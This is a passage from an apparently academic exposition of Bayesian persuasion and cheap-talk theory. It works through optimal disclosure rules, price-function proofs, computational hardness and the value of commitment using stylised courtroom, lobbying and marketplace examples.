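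### When only the average matters

Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver approves the project if she expects its quality to be at least 0.7, and the sender gets 1 if she approves and 0 otherwise. Because there are infinitely many states, a linear program could only approximate the problem by dividing the interval into small steps. But the sender's payoff depends only on the mean of the receiver's posterior, so it can be plotted as a function of that mean, equal to 0 below 0.7 and 1 from there on.

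A string stretched over this graph overstates the payoff the sender can get. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at a mean of 0 to 1 at a mean of 0.7, so its height at the prior mean of 0.5 is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. To get that payoff, the sender would need the receiver's expectation to be 0.7 with probability 0.714 and 0 with probability 0.286. But she expects a quality of 0 only if she is certain that the project is worthless, and worthless projects have probability zero. Even the best 71.4 percent of projects have an average quality of 0.643, which is too low for approval.

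The sender can pool all the projects with a quality above 0.4. Their average is exactly 0.7, so the receiver approves them all, and he gets 0.6. Full disclosure would give him 0.3. No rule can give him more than 0.6. If the receiver approves a share q of projects, their average quality is at most 1 − q/2, the average of the best q. She approves only if the average is at least 0.7, so q can be at most 0.6.

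The string fails because posterior means are more constrained than posteriors. Every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some rule, as the last section showed, but Kamenica warns that the same is not true of posterior means. A distribution of posterior means must also be no more spread out than the prior, in the sense that the prior is a mean-preserving spread of it. This means that one can recover the prior by replacing each posterior mean with a gamble that has the same average, over the states the receiver still considers possible. The string's solution fails this test because its variance is 0.1, while that of the uniform prior is 1/12, or about 0.083.

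With two states, labelled 0 and 1, the mean equals the probability of state 1. The prior puts all its weight on the two extremes, so no distribution with the same mean is more spread out. The extra condition therefore never matters, which is why the string worked in the courtroom example.

The height of the string at the prior mean is still an upper bound on the sender's payoff. If the string lies strictly above the graph there, the sender can do better than disclosing nothing.

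### A second drawing

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) showed how to graph the mean-preserving-spread condition. For a given disclosure rule, let G(t) be the probability that the posterior mean is at most t, and let c(x) be the area under G from 0 to x. The function c is convex. If the sender discloses nothing, the posterior mean is always 0.5, so c is 0 up to x = 0.5 and x − 0.5 after that. If he discloses everything, c(x) = x²/2. More informative rules have higher curves, so every rule's curve lies between these two. Conversely, every convex function between the two curves comes from some disclosure rule.

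In the example, the receiver withholds approval when the posterior mean is below 0.7. The probability of this is the slope of c just to the left of 0.7, so the sender wants that slope to be as small as possible. Under full disclosure it is 0.7, which leaves a payoff of 0.3. To do better, he looks for the flattest straight line that

- ends at x = 0.7, at a height of at least 0.2, which is the height of the no-disclosure curve there, and
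- nowhere rises above x²/2, the full-disclosure curve.

The line through (0.7, 0.2) that is tangent to x²/2 at x = 0.4 has slope 0.4, so the sender's payoff is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The drawing also shows the rule. The curve follows x²/2 up to 0.4, so the sender reveals each state below 0.4. It then follows the straight line, so he pools the states above 0.4. Rather than reveal the states below 0.4, he could pool them in a separate group. The curve would change there, but its slope just before 0.7 would still be 0.4, so his payoff would be the same.

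No randomisation is necessary in this example. A rule in which each state always produces the same message is called partitional. The prosecutor had to randomise, implicating exactly three in seven innocent defendants, because all innocent defendants were alike in the model. Kamenica notes that when there is a continuum of states and the receiver has finitely many actions, the sender can do just as well using only partitional rules.

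### Proving optimality with prices

When the receiver has more actions, guessing a good rule is often easier than proving that nothing beats it. Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, supply the proof by treating the sender as a consumer who buys posterior beliefs and pays for them with the prior. All it takes is a price function p that is convex and nowhere lower than the sender's payoff. The average of p under the prior is then an upper bound on what any rule can give him, for two reasons:

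1. Since p is never below his payoff, his expected payoff from any rule is at most the average of p over the posterior means that the rule produces.
2. Since p is convex, spreading a distribution out can only raise its average. The prior is a mean-preserving spread of those posterior means, so the average of p under the prior is at least as high.

In the example, the function that is 0 up to 0.4 and then rises with slope 1/0.3 is convex, equals 1 at 0.7, and is never below the payoff. Its average under the uniform prior is the area of a triangle with base 0.6 and height 2, which is 0.6. The pooling rule attains 0.6, so it is optimal.

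A project's price is the net number of approvals it adds. A project of quality 1 has a price of 2 because pooling it with a project of quality 0.4 gives an average of 0.7, and the receiver approves both. A project of quality 0.7 has a price of 1 because it adds only its own approval. A project of quality 0.55 has a price of only 0.5 because getting it approved uses surplus quality that would have gotten half a project of quality 0.4 approved.

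The two reasons also show how to find the prices. For the bound to be exact, p must equal the payoff at every posterior mean the rule produces, and it must be linear across every set of states the rule pools. Here, the only function that meets both conditions is 0 for the revealed states below 0.4 and a straight line from 0.4 to 1 that equals 1 at a mean of 0.7.

### Censorship and bi-pooling

Upper censorship reveals the states below a cutoff and pools those above it. It suits a sender whose payoff is an S-shaped function of the posterior mean. Such a payoff is convex at low values, where he gains from revealing more, and concave at high values, where he does not. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) identify exactly which payoffs make upper censorship optimal for every prior.

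Censorship is not always enough. Suppose that the sender still has a uniform state, but the receiver now has a middle action, which she takes when her expectation is between 1/3 and 2/3, and a high action for anything above that. The sender gets 0 from the low action, 1 from the middle one and 3 from the high one. If every message has to cover an unbroken interval of states, his best payoff is 2, which he gets by pooling everything above 1/3. The following rule does better:

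| Quality of the project | Message | Mean quality given the message | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.167 | Low | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0.167 to 0.229 | High | 0.667 | 3 |
| 0.229 to 0.438 | Middle | 0.333 | 1 |
| Above 0.438 | High | 0.667 | 3 |

This rule gives him 25/12, or about 2.08. It is optimal even though a project of quality 0.2 gets the high action and one of quality 0.3 gets only the middle one. The proof uses the price function that is 0 up to 1/6 and then 6x − 1, which is convex, is never below the payoff and averages exactly 25/12.

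This is a bi-pooling rule. The sender divides the states into intervals, and within each he reveals the state, pools all the states, or produces just two posterior means, as he does here between 1/6 and 1. When the state is one-dimensional and only its mean matters, some bi-pooling rule is optimal. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, credit this result to two groups (Arieli, Babichenko, Smorodinsky and Yamashita; Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack) and extend it to states with several dimensions.

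### Prices for any problem

Prices also work when the sender's payoff depends on more than the posterior mean. Dworczak and Kolotilin put a price p(ω) on each state and require that, for every belief μ, the expected price Σ μ(ω) p(ω) be at least the sender's value v̂(μ). Posteriors average to the prior, so the expected price under the prior is again an upper bound on his payoff. In their interpretation, the states are resources that a producer owns in the quantities given by the prior. Each posterior μ is a recipe that uses the resources in proportions μ and earns v̂(μ). A wholesaler who wants to buy the whole stock looks for the lowest total price at which no recipe earns more than the wholesaler would pay for the resources it uses.

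In the courtroom, the prices are 2 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one, so the total is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The price for a guilty defendant is 2 because each one lets the prosecutor convict an innocent defendant as well. For the foundation that could fund one of two projects, the prices are 0 when both projects are bad and 1.5 in the other two states. Since the foundation funds a project only when the probability that both are bad is at most one third, no belief is worth more than its expected price. The total is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which proves that the adviser's rule in the last section was the best.

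The prices define a flat surface that lies above the value function and is as low as possible at the prior. With finitely many states, all of them possible under the prior, Dworczak and Kolotilin show that a surface touching the concave envelope at the prior always exists. With infinitely many, the surface may have to be vertical, like the tangent to √x at 0, and then no suitable prices exist. Dworczak and Kolotilin rule this out when the value function has bounded steepness. The payoff in the approval example jumps at 0.7, so this result does not apply, but once suitable prices are found, the proof that the rule is optimal requires only that the payoff be bounded.

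The same approach gives the best rule in Rayo and Segal's model, where the sender values the product of the receiver's expectations of two quantities, x₁ and x₂. The product x₁x₂ equals ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which is convex in the sum and concave in the difference, so the sender wants to reveal as much as possible about the sum and as little as possible about the difference. Dworczak and Kolotilin find that, under regularity conditions, the best rule reveals only a weighted sum of the two quantities.

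### Matching states in pairs

When the receiver chooses an action on a scale, such as a price or an amount to invest, obedience often requires only that, given the recommendation, her expected gain from raising the action slightly is zero. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2025) uses this condition to connect persuasion to optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two given populations, such as workers and firms, as profitably as possible. In persuasion only the population of states is given, and the sender chooses both the distribution of actions and how to match them to states, subject to obedience.

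Some optimal rule never pools more than two states in one message, provided that the receiver's expected payoff has a single peak as her action varies, whatever her belief. If a message leaves her with three possible states, the sender can split it into messages with at most two states each that lead to the same action. For example, the sender can split the pool of projects with quality between 0.4 and 1 by pairing each quality 0.4 + t with 1 − t. The sender might then tell the receiver that the quality is either 0.5 or 0.9. Every pair averages 0.7, as the whole pool does.

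To see why the single peak matters, suppose the sender has three castles, one of them undefended, and the receiver may attack any two. If the sender says nothing, the receiver hits the undefended castle two times out of three. If every message narrows the possibilities to two castles, she attacks both and always hits the undefended one.

A sender who pairs states must choose which ones to match. The sender could pair the lowest states with the highest, or pair moderate states with each other. Kolotilin and colleagues give conditions under which more extreme pairs should lead to higher actions. When the receiver's action equals her expectation of the state, this holds if the sender's marginal gain from a higher action is convex in the state. Their theory also covers partisan gerrymandering, where the states are voters and the messages are districts. In one known solution, a party puts its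 most extreme supporters in districts with its most extreme opponents.

They also find that, with three or more states, disclosing nothing is suboptimal for almost all sender payoffs, even when the receiver would always like to move the action in the opposite direction from the sender. The lobbyist in the last section sometimes preferred to commission no study, but his payoff depended on beliefs only through the mean, apart from terms that no rule could change, and Kolotilin and colleagues show that this case is an exception. Mean-based methods are popular because they are tractable, but their conclusions about when to disclose nothing may not hold after a small change in payoffs.

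### How hard is it to compute?

The time needed to solve a linear program grows only as a polynomial in its size, so computer scientists consider it easy. Yet Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's best payoff can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class of counting problems. Kamenica illustrates this class with the travelling salesman problem, where counting the routes through a set of cities that are shorter than some distance is at least as hard as determining whether any exist.

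The two results are consistent because they measure the size of the problem differently. Suppose that the adviser has 20 stocks instead of two, each independently low, moderate or high. Sixty probabilities describe the prior completely, but there are 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion, and the linear program has about 70 billion unknowns. It is easy relative to the list of states and enormous relative to the sixty numbers. Dughmi and Xu therefore ask how hard the problem is when the algorithm receives only a short description of the prior:

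| What the algorithm receives | Result |
|---|---|
| A full list of states and their probabilities | The linear program finds the best rule in polynomial time |
| One distribution of payoffs, shared by all actions, which are independent | An algorithm finds the best rule in polynomial time |
| A different distribution for each action, all independent | Computing the sender's best payoff is #P-hard |
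| Random samples from any prior | An algorithm comes close to the best payoff in polynomial time if the receiver accepts nearly best recommendations |

When all the actions are alike, there is an optimal rule that treats them alike, so it produces only two beliefs about an action, one if the sender recommends it and one if he doesn't. In the two-stock example, the recommended stock is moderate with probability 5/9 and the other with probability 1/9. Finding the best pair of beliefs is like designing an auction for one item, where recommending an action corresponds to awarding the item to a bidder. Dughmi and Xu use Border's theorem, an existing result about auctions that describes the chances of winning a seller can offer to each type of bidder. The analogy doesn't hold when the actions differ.

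When the n actions are identical, a much simpler rule labels each one "high" or "low" separately, with a 1/n chance of "high". At least one action is then "high" more than 63 percent of the time. If payoffs are not negative, the sender gets at least 63 percent of the best possible payoff. Because the labels are independent, several advisers who each know about a single stock could carry out the rule without coordinating.

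The hardness result covers only computing the exact value of the sender's best payoff. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether an algorithm could produce the right recommendation for each state as it arises without computing that value. They also give an approximation method for unknown priors. It draws a sample of states, solves the linear program as if these were the only ones, and comes within any chosen margin ε of the best payoff, in time polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε. However, the recommended actions may be worse for the receiver than the best available action by up to ε. They show that any fast method that works only from samples must either fall short of the sender's best payoff or sometimes recommend actions that are not the receiver's best.

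*Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) proves that when the receiver has private information about her own payoffs, even coming within a constant factor of the sender's best payoff is NP-hard with only two actions.

The sampling method assumes that a receiver who is almost indifferent will follow the sender's recommendation. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) instead lets her choose any action that is nearly best. Recommending a single action is then no longer enough. In an example with two actions and three states, every rule that only makes such recommendations gives the sender at most half of what he could get. The paper instead uses each message to represent the whole set of actions she might take after seeing it, and sets up a linear program over these sets. With n actions and m states, the number of sets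 that can occur is at most about n raised to a multiple of m, so the program stays manageable only when there are few states.

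## Computing what the sender gets without commitment

The value of commitment is the sender's payoff with commitment minus his payoff in his best cheap-talk equilibrium. For the prosecutor it is 60 percentage points, because he gets 60 percent of defendants convicted with the best disclosure rule and none with cheap talk.

The value of commitment is never negative because, as Hancart (2025) explains in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, someone who can commit can replicate whatever he would do without commitment.

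The definition takes the *best* cheap-talk equilibrium as its baseline. A sender who expects the babbling equilibrium instead gains more from commitment than the definition suggests. The gain also changes if the alternative to commitment is evidence that the receiver can check, rather than cheap talk.

### When the sender can prove what he says

Suppose the prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty and can prove it. He may stay silent, but he cannot lie. If the defendant is guilty, he proves it and the judge convicts. If he says nothing, the judge concludes that he has no proof of guilt and acquits. She convicts 30 percent of defendants, the same as under full disclosure.

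Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman whose customers expect any information he withholds to be unfavourable, and Sanford Grossman reached the same conclusion that year. With more than two states, unravelling happens in steps. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, sellers can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller kept silent, buyers would pay 5.5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more would do better to prove it. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller's quality is 5 or less and pay only 3, so sellers with a quality of 4 or 5 would prove theirs too. The price without proof falls to 2, then to 1.5 and finally to 1, when only the worst product is left.

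A small cost of proof does not stop unravelling. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full unravelling remains an equilibrium unless the cost would leave some senders worse off than being taken for the worst type. Suppose a seller of quality 2 gets 1 if he stays silent and buyers take him for the worst type. If proof costs 0.4, he keeps 1.6 by proving his quality, so he does. If proof costs 1.5, he would keep only 0.5, so he stays silent. Unravelling can also stop when buyers are unsure whether a seller has proof, since a seller with bad news can then pass for one who has none.

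The prosecutor's 30 percent depends on there being only one kind of innocent defendant. When he can prove only "guilty" or "innocent", he cannot group the guilty with just some of the innocent. Suppose instead that every guilty defendant was near the scene of the crime, and so were three in seven of the innocent ones. If the prosecutor can prove that a defendant was near the scene without revealing whether the defendant is guilty, then in one equilibrium he does so for every defendant who was there. The judge's probability of guilt for these defendants is 0.5 and she convicts them, so he gets his 60 percent without commitment.

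In the two-state courtroom, the outcomes are as follows:

| What the prosecutor can do | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, with no proof | 0% | 70% |
| Prove the truth or stay silent | 30% | 100% |
| Commit to a disclosure rule | 60% | 70% |

Commitment gains the prosecutor 60 points over cheap talk and 30 over verifiable evidence. With commitment, the judge learns more than she would from cheap talk, though not enough to improve her verdicts, and less than she would from verifiable evidence. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) derives these opposite effects in a model that includes all three situations.

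### Every message must pay the same

Cheap talk is harder to analyse than evidence, because the receiver's trust in a message depends on the sender's temptation to misuse it. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) solved the problem for senders with state-independent preferences, who care only about the receiver's action. The paper's examples include salespeople on commission, politicians who want to win elections and lawyers who want favourable rulings.

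The leading example in "Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives" is a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, and only the think tank knows which. The lawmaker initially thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank's payoff is 0 if she keeps the status quo, 1 if she passes reform 1 and 2 if she passes reform 2. She passes a reform if she is more than 3/4 confident that it is good. At exactly 3/4 she is indifferent between that reform and the status quo, and if neither reform reaches 3/4 she keeps the status quo.

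Let p be her probability that reform 2 is the good one. The think tank's value function is 1 when p is at most 1/4, 0 when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 when p is at least 3/4. The prior is 1/2, so the think tank gets 0 if it says nothing.

Honest recommendations would give the think tank a payoff of 1 when reform 1 is good and 2 when reform 2 is good, but they are not an equilibrium. If the lawmaker believed them, the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time, and its advice would be worthless. More generally, because the think tank doesn't care which reform is good, it would always send whichever message gave it the highest payoff. In equilibrium, then, all the messages it sends must give it the same payoff.

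A sender who can commit to a disclosure rule can join any two points on the graph of his value function with a straight line, but without commitment he can only join points at the same height.

Such lines are easier to find when the receiver is indifferent. When p is 3/4, the lawmaker may pass reform 2 always, never or some of the time, so the think tank's expected payoff at that belief can be anything from 0 to 2. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a distribution of posteriors and a payoff s are an equilibrium outcome exactly when the posteriors average to the prior and, at each posterior, the receiver has a best response that gives the sender s.

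### Weakening the tempting message

To find the best payoff of this kind, Lipnowski and Ravid first ignore the sender's incentives. They say that a disclosure rule *secures* a payoff s if the sender gets at least s after every message. Full disclosure secures 1 for the think tank, which gets 1 when reform 1 is good and 2 when reform 2 is good. No rule secures more, because the lawmaker's posteriors average to 1/2. This means p must be 1/2 or lower after at least one message, and the think tank can get at most 1 after that message.

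Their main theorem is that any payoff at least as high as the sender gets from saying nothing is an equilibrium payoff if and only if some rule secures it. The think tank can therefore get 1 from cheap talk, even though the rule that secures 1 is not itself an equilibrium. To get 1 this way, it has to make the tempting message, "pass reform 2", less convincing.

The think tank always sends "pass reform 2" when reform 2 is good and sends it one time in three when reform 1 is good. After that message, the lawmaker's probability that reform 2 is good is ½ / (½ + ½ × ⅓) = 3/4. She is then indifferent about passing reform 2, and in equilibrium she passes it half the time, which gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. After "pass reform 1" she is certain that reform 1 is good and passes it, which also gives the think tank 1. Because both messages give it the same payoff, the think tank is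 willing to send them with the required probabilities.

The general proof works in the same way. We start with a rule that secures s. For each message that would give the sender more than s, we move the receiver's belief back toward the prior, to the belief nearest the prior at which s is still a possible payoff. Such a belief exists because the sender's payoff at the prior is at most s, and an indifferent receiver can fill any jump in between by randomising. We then adjust how often each message appears so that the beliefs still average to the prior. Every message now gives the sender s.

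A sender can dilute a message that would give him too high a payoff, but diluting cannot fix one whose payoff is too low. What he can get from cheap talk therefore depends on the lowest payoff from any message he would have to send.

### Two envelopes

With commitment, the sender's best payoff is the height of the concave envelope at the prior. Lipnowski and Ravid show that without commitment it is the height of the *quasiconcave* envelope, the smallest function that lies nowhere below the value function and has no dip between two higher points. The concave envelope is like a string pulled tight over the graph, while the quasiconcave envelope fills each valley only to the height of the lower of its two rims.

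With two states, the sender's best cheap-talk payoff at a prior μ₀ is the smaller of two maxima of the value function, one taken over beliefs at or below μ₀ and the other over beliefs at or above μ₀.

In the courtroom, the highest value to the left of 0.3 is 0 and the highest to the right is 1, so the prosecutor gets the smaller of the two, 0. No message would both lower the judge's belief in guilt and lead to a conviction, so he can't draw a flat line above 0. For the think tank at a prior of 1/2, the two values are 1 and 2, so it gets 1. Reform 1 is only the think tank's second choice, but the lawmaker listens because the think tank might recommend it. Lipnowski and Ravid note that if only one reform were available, the think tank would do no better than if it said nothing.

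The think tank's concave envelope is 1 + 4p/3 up to p = 3/4 and 2 from there on. At p = 1/2 its height is 5/3, so the value of commitment is 2/3. This height is a weighted average of the envelope's values at p = 0 and p = 3/4, with weights 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The cheap-talk equilibrium above has the same posteriors and weights, so the best committed rule is also the same. It sends "pass reform 2" whenever reform 2 is good and with probability 1/3 when it isn't.

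The whole gap comes from what the lawmaker does when she hears "pass reform 2" and is indifferent. She always complies if the think tank can commit, which gives it 2, but she complies only half the time if it can't, which gives it 1 on average. Because this message is sent two-thirds of the time, the think tank's expected payoff is 2/3 lower without commitment. She cannot comply more often in that case, because the think tank would then send the message every time. Her expected payoff is the same with or without commitment.

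The example works the same way with more reforms. Suppose there are ten, whose benefits to the lawmaker are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Her payoff from passing a reform is its benefit minus 0.8, and the think tank's payoff is the number of the reform she passes. The best of m reforms has an average benefit of m/(m + 1), so she will consider passing it only if m is at least 4. In the think tank's best cheap-talk equilibrium, it names the best of reforms 7 to 10. The lawmaker is then indifferent between passing the named reform and passing nothing. She passes reform 7 whenever it is named, but reform 10 only 70 percent of the time, so that every recommendation gives the think tank an average payoff of 7. If the think tank could commit to the same recommendations, she would always follow them, and its average payoff would be 8.5. The value of commitment is therefore at least 1.5.

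Her hesitation is inefficient, since the think tank would gain if she always complied and she would lose nothing. According to *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, when the sender's payoff is state-independent and some further assumptions hold, any cheap-talk outcome in which communication affects the receiver's action is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make at least one party better off and neither worse off.

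### Why commitment is nearly always worth something

Lipnowski and Ravid use the two envelopes to prove a result for settings with finitely many states and actions. For almost every prior, either cheap talk gives the sender the highest payoff he could get at any belief, or he would strictly gain from commitment.

The proof is geometric. With finitely many actions, the quasiconcave envelope takes only finitely many values, so its graph looks like a set of flat terraces. A prior chosen at random has zero probability of lying on the edge of a terrace. Suppose the prior is inside a terrace that is not the highest, and let B be a belief at which the sender gets his highest payoff. A short enough step from the prior directly away from B ends at a belief A on the same terrace, where cheap talk gives the sender the same payoff as at the prior.

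The prior now lies on the line between A and B, so a sender who can commit can use a rule that usually moves the receiver's belief to A and occasionally to B. At A he can then get the terrace's payoff, and at B he gets his highest payoff. His average payoff is higher than the terrace's, so he gains from being able to commit.

The theorem does not give the size of the gain from commitment. The think tank gains 4p/3 at any prior p below 3/4. This is almost zero when reform 2 is very unlikely to be good and almost 1 when p is just below 3/4. At 3/4 the gain drops to zero, because the lawmaker is already willing to pass reform 2.

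The drop is even sharper for the adviser who wants a foundation to fund either of two projects. If the prior probability that both projects are bad is one third or less, he can name a project. He has no preference between them, so the foundation can believe him, and it always funds one. At the prior of 0.4 that we used earlier, cheap talk gives him nothing, because the foundation's posteriors must average to 0.4 and so cannot all be at or below its threshold of one third. Commitment is worth 0.9 to him at a prior of 0.4 and nothing at one third.

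The theorem can fail when the receiver's response changes smoothly. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a seller has several products and wants the buyer to choose any one of them over an outside option whose value only she knows. His best cheap-talk strategy is to tell her which product is best for her. Suppose there are two products, and their values and the value of the outside option are all uniform between 0 and 1. If he says nothing, she expects a value of 0.5 from either product and buys half the time. If he names the better one, she expects 2/3 from it and buys two-thirds of the time. Commitment would not raise that probability, even though a sale is not certain.

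The result depends on how outside options are distributed. If good outside options are more common, so that the probability of one worth less than t is t², naming the better product leads to a sale only 4/9 of the time. Also revealing how good that product is would raise this to 1/2, but this requires commitment, because otherwise the seller would always describe the product as excellent.

### Adding a mediator

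A sender who cannot commit to a disclosure rule might rely on a mediator who can. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023), the sender reports to a mediator, which could be a person or an automated procedure. The mediator commits to a possibly random rule for turning reports into messages, but cannot check whether a report is true.

Their example is an online platform that lists a piece of software. The software suits either general users or specialists, and only the seller knows which. The potential buyers are two general users and one specialist. The price is 1/3, and the software is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and 0 to anyone else, so each buyer buys if the probability that it suits them is at least 1/3. Let μ be the buyers' shared probability that it suits specialists. The seller sells 2 units when μ is below 1/3, 3 when μ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 1 when μ is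 above 2/3.

Suppose that the prior is 1/4. Cheap talk gives the seller 2, which is also what he gets from saying nothing. Corrao and Dai's method gives the following rule as the best for a mediator:

| | Message "general" | Message "either" | Message "specialist" | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller reports that it suits general users | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Seller reports that it suits specialists | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
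| Buyers' probability that it suits specialists | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | |
| Units sold | 2 | 3 | 1 | |

Both reports lead to average sales of 2.5, so the seller has no reason to lie. If he could send the messages himself, he would always choose "either", and buyers would ignore it. When the platform sends "either", the message stays informative because the platform sometimes sends "specialist" instead, which costs the seller two sales. Only a seller who reports that the software suits specialists faces that risk, and it cancels his better chance of getting "either".

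In cheap talk, the sender's payoff must be the same for every message. With a mediator it can vary, but Corrao and Dai show that it must have zero covariance with the receiver's beliefs. If sales tended to be higher when buyers thought the software suited specialists, the seller would always report that it did, and if sales tended to be lower, he would always report the opposite.

A mediator never closes the whole gap between cheap talk and persuasion. Corrao and Dai prove this by changing the mediator's rule slightly, so that each message becomes more likely if it pays the sender more than average and less likely if it pays less, in proportion to the difference. The average belief stays at the prior because payoffs and beliefs have zero covariance. A sender who could commit to a rule based on the true state could therefore use the new probabilities and get a higher payoff. The change fails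 to improve a mediated outcome only when every message pays the same, and cheap talk can already produce those outcomes.

If we continue the change until the message "specialist" disappears, the platform sends "either" 75 percent of the time and "general" 25 percent. This is the best committed rule and sells 2.75 units on average. The platform could carry it out only if it could check what the software does. Otherwise, every seller would report that its software suits specialists, since that report would always produce the message "either".

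A mediator does not always help. With finitely many actions, Corrao and Dai find that for almost every prior it helps only when there is some direction in which a belief near the prior gives the sender more than cheap talk does, and a belief farther out gives him less. The software seller meets this condition, since sales rise to 3 and then fall to 1 as buyers become surer that the software suits specialists. The think tank does not, because once the lawmaker is more than 3/4 sure of reform 2, she passes it however sure she becomes, so there is no worse outcome farther out to deter the think tank from misreporting. The prosecutor is in the same position, and a mediator would win him no convictions.

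Lipnowski and Ravid show that a sender with state-independent preferences gets no more from many rounds of conversation than from one message, although the receiver may benefit.

### When messages cost something

Some senders can also take actions that cost them something or affect the receiver directly, as when a firm pays for a certificate or a plaintiff hires expensive lawyers. *A belief-based approach to signaling* (Koessler, Laclau and Tomala, 2025) covers a sender who chooses one of these actions as a signal and can add a free message. If his preferences are state-independent, the method hardly changes. The graph now shows, for each belief, the highest payoff that any signal would give him if the receiver held that belief. Its quasiconcave envelope gives his best equilibrium payoff.

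When signals are costly, every equilibrium must also meet another condition. For each signal the sender might switch to, the receiver must be able to hold some belief that makes the switch unprofitable. Free messages meet this condition automatically, because the receiver can treat an unexpected message like one she expected. She cannot do this with a costly signal, which changes the payoffs whatever she believes. Koessler and colleagues show that this condition never lowers the best payoff of a sender with state-independent preferences.

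They also study senders whose payoffs depend on the state, such as a plaintiff who knows whether his case is strong. Suppose 30 percent of plaintiffs have strong cases. Any plaintiff gets 0 from dropping the case and 1 from settling. A trial is worth 2 to a plaintiff with a strong case and −1 to one with a weak case. The defendant prefers to settle if she thinks the probability of a strong case is above 1/2 and to fight if it is lower.

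Without commitment, every plaintiff with a strong case sues, and so do three in seven of those with weak ones. The defendant then believes that a plaintiff who sues has a strong case with probability 1/2. She settles half the time, so plaintiffs with weak cases gain nothing on average by suing. Those with strong cases get 1.5 on average, and the average over all plaintiffs is 0.45. If the plaintiff could commit to a rule for when to sue before learning how strong his case was, the same proportions would sue but the defendant would always settle, raising the overall average to 0.6. Plaintiffs with weak cases would get 3/7 on average instead of 0, while those with strong cases would get 1 instead of 1.5.

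A more aggressive defendant reverses which plaintiffs gain from commitment. If she settles only when the probability of a strong case is at least 0.8, she fights every suit under the best commitment. Strong plaintiffs then get 2 instead of 1.5, and weak ones lose about 0.11 on average instead of breaking even. The value of commitment is positive against both defendants because it is an average taken before the plaintiff knows whether his case is strong. A plaintiff who already knew his case was strong would want to commit against the aggressive defendant but not against the one who settles easily.

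## Testing whether commitment is worth anything

The two envelopes in the last section work for senders who care only about the receiver's action, but many senders also care about the state. A surgeon, for example, may want to operate more often than patients would like, but not on healthy people. No single curve gives such a sender's best cheap-talk payoff. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, trace the difficulty to how the receiver breaks ties when she is indifferent between actions. A sender who doesn't care about the state must get the same payoff from every message, which determines how the receiver breaks them. The surgeon may strictly prefer one message when the patient is ill and another when the patient is healthy, so several ways of breaking ties could keep him honest. Lyu and Suen give a finite procedure for searching through them when there are two states.

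With more states, the search can become intractable. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that even approximating the sender's best cheap-talk payoff within a certain margin is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than she would get with no information. They found fast methods for cases where the number of states is fixed or the receiver has only two actions.

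Persuasion is easier because every message can be a recommendation that the receiver follows, so the only unknowns are the sender's probabilities. In cheap talk the receiver may have to randomise, as the lawmaker did, and her probabilities are unknown too. Let ρ(a | m) be the probability that she takes action a after message m. The sender is willing to send m in state ω only if

Σ ρ(a | m) v(a, ω) ≥ Σ ρ(a | m′) v(a, ω) for every other message m′,

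where the sums run over actions. This condition applies only in states where he actually sends m, and which actions she is willing to take after m depends in turn on when he sends it. Each party's unknowns decide which constraints apply to the other, so the problem is no longer linear.

Kamenica and Lin found a way to learn whether commitment is worth anything without solving the cheap-talk game at all.

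### Solve for the best rule and look for randomisation

The setting has finitely many states and actions. One table lists the sender's payoff for each action in each state, another lists the receiver's, and every entry lies between 0 and 1. A statement holds *generically* if the pairs of tables that violate it make up a zero share of all possible pairs. Violations typically involve exact ties between payoffs, which would have probability zero if we drew the entries at random.

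Kamenica and Lin prove that, generically, commitment is valuable if and only if a committed sender does strictly better by randomising than by using any partitional rule.

The test requires solving the linear program for the best rule, which gives the probabilities π(a | ω). For almost all sender payoffs the program has only one solution, and commitment is valuable exactly when at least one probability in that solution lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is therefore easy to tell whether commitment has any value, even in problems where it is hard to say how much.

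For a prior probability of guilt of 0.3, the program gave x = 1 and y = 3/7. Since y is strictly between 0 and 1, the rule randomises, so commitment is valuable. If the prior is 0.7, the solution is x = 1 and y = 1, because the judge is already willing to convict everyone. That rule never randomises, and the prosecutor gets all his convictions without committing to anything.

The adviser with two stocks is a less obvious case. His best rule recommended the moderate stock when exactly one was moderate and otherwise chose at random, but he doesn't need to randomize. He could instead recommend a high stock over a low one, and the first stock when the two are alike. The investor would still follow his advice, and the adviser would still get 5/9. His payoffs contain ties, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but its conclusion still holds. Under this rule the investor buys a moderate stock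 whenever there is one, which is all the adviser wants, so he is never tempted to misreport.

### Why a best rule without randomisation needs no commitment

Suppose that some partitional rule is optimal. After hearing a message, the receiver then knows only that the state is in a particular set. There are finitely many such sets, and for almost all payoffs she has a single best action for each of them, by some margin. The sender could therefore alter the rule slightly without changing any of the receiver's responses.

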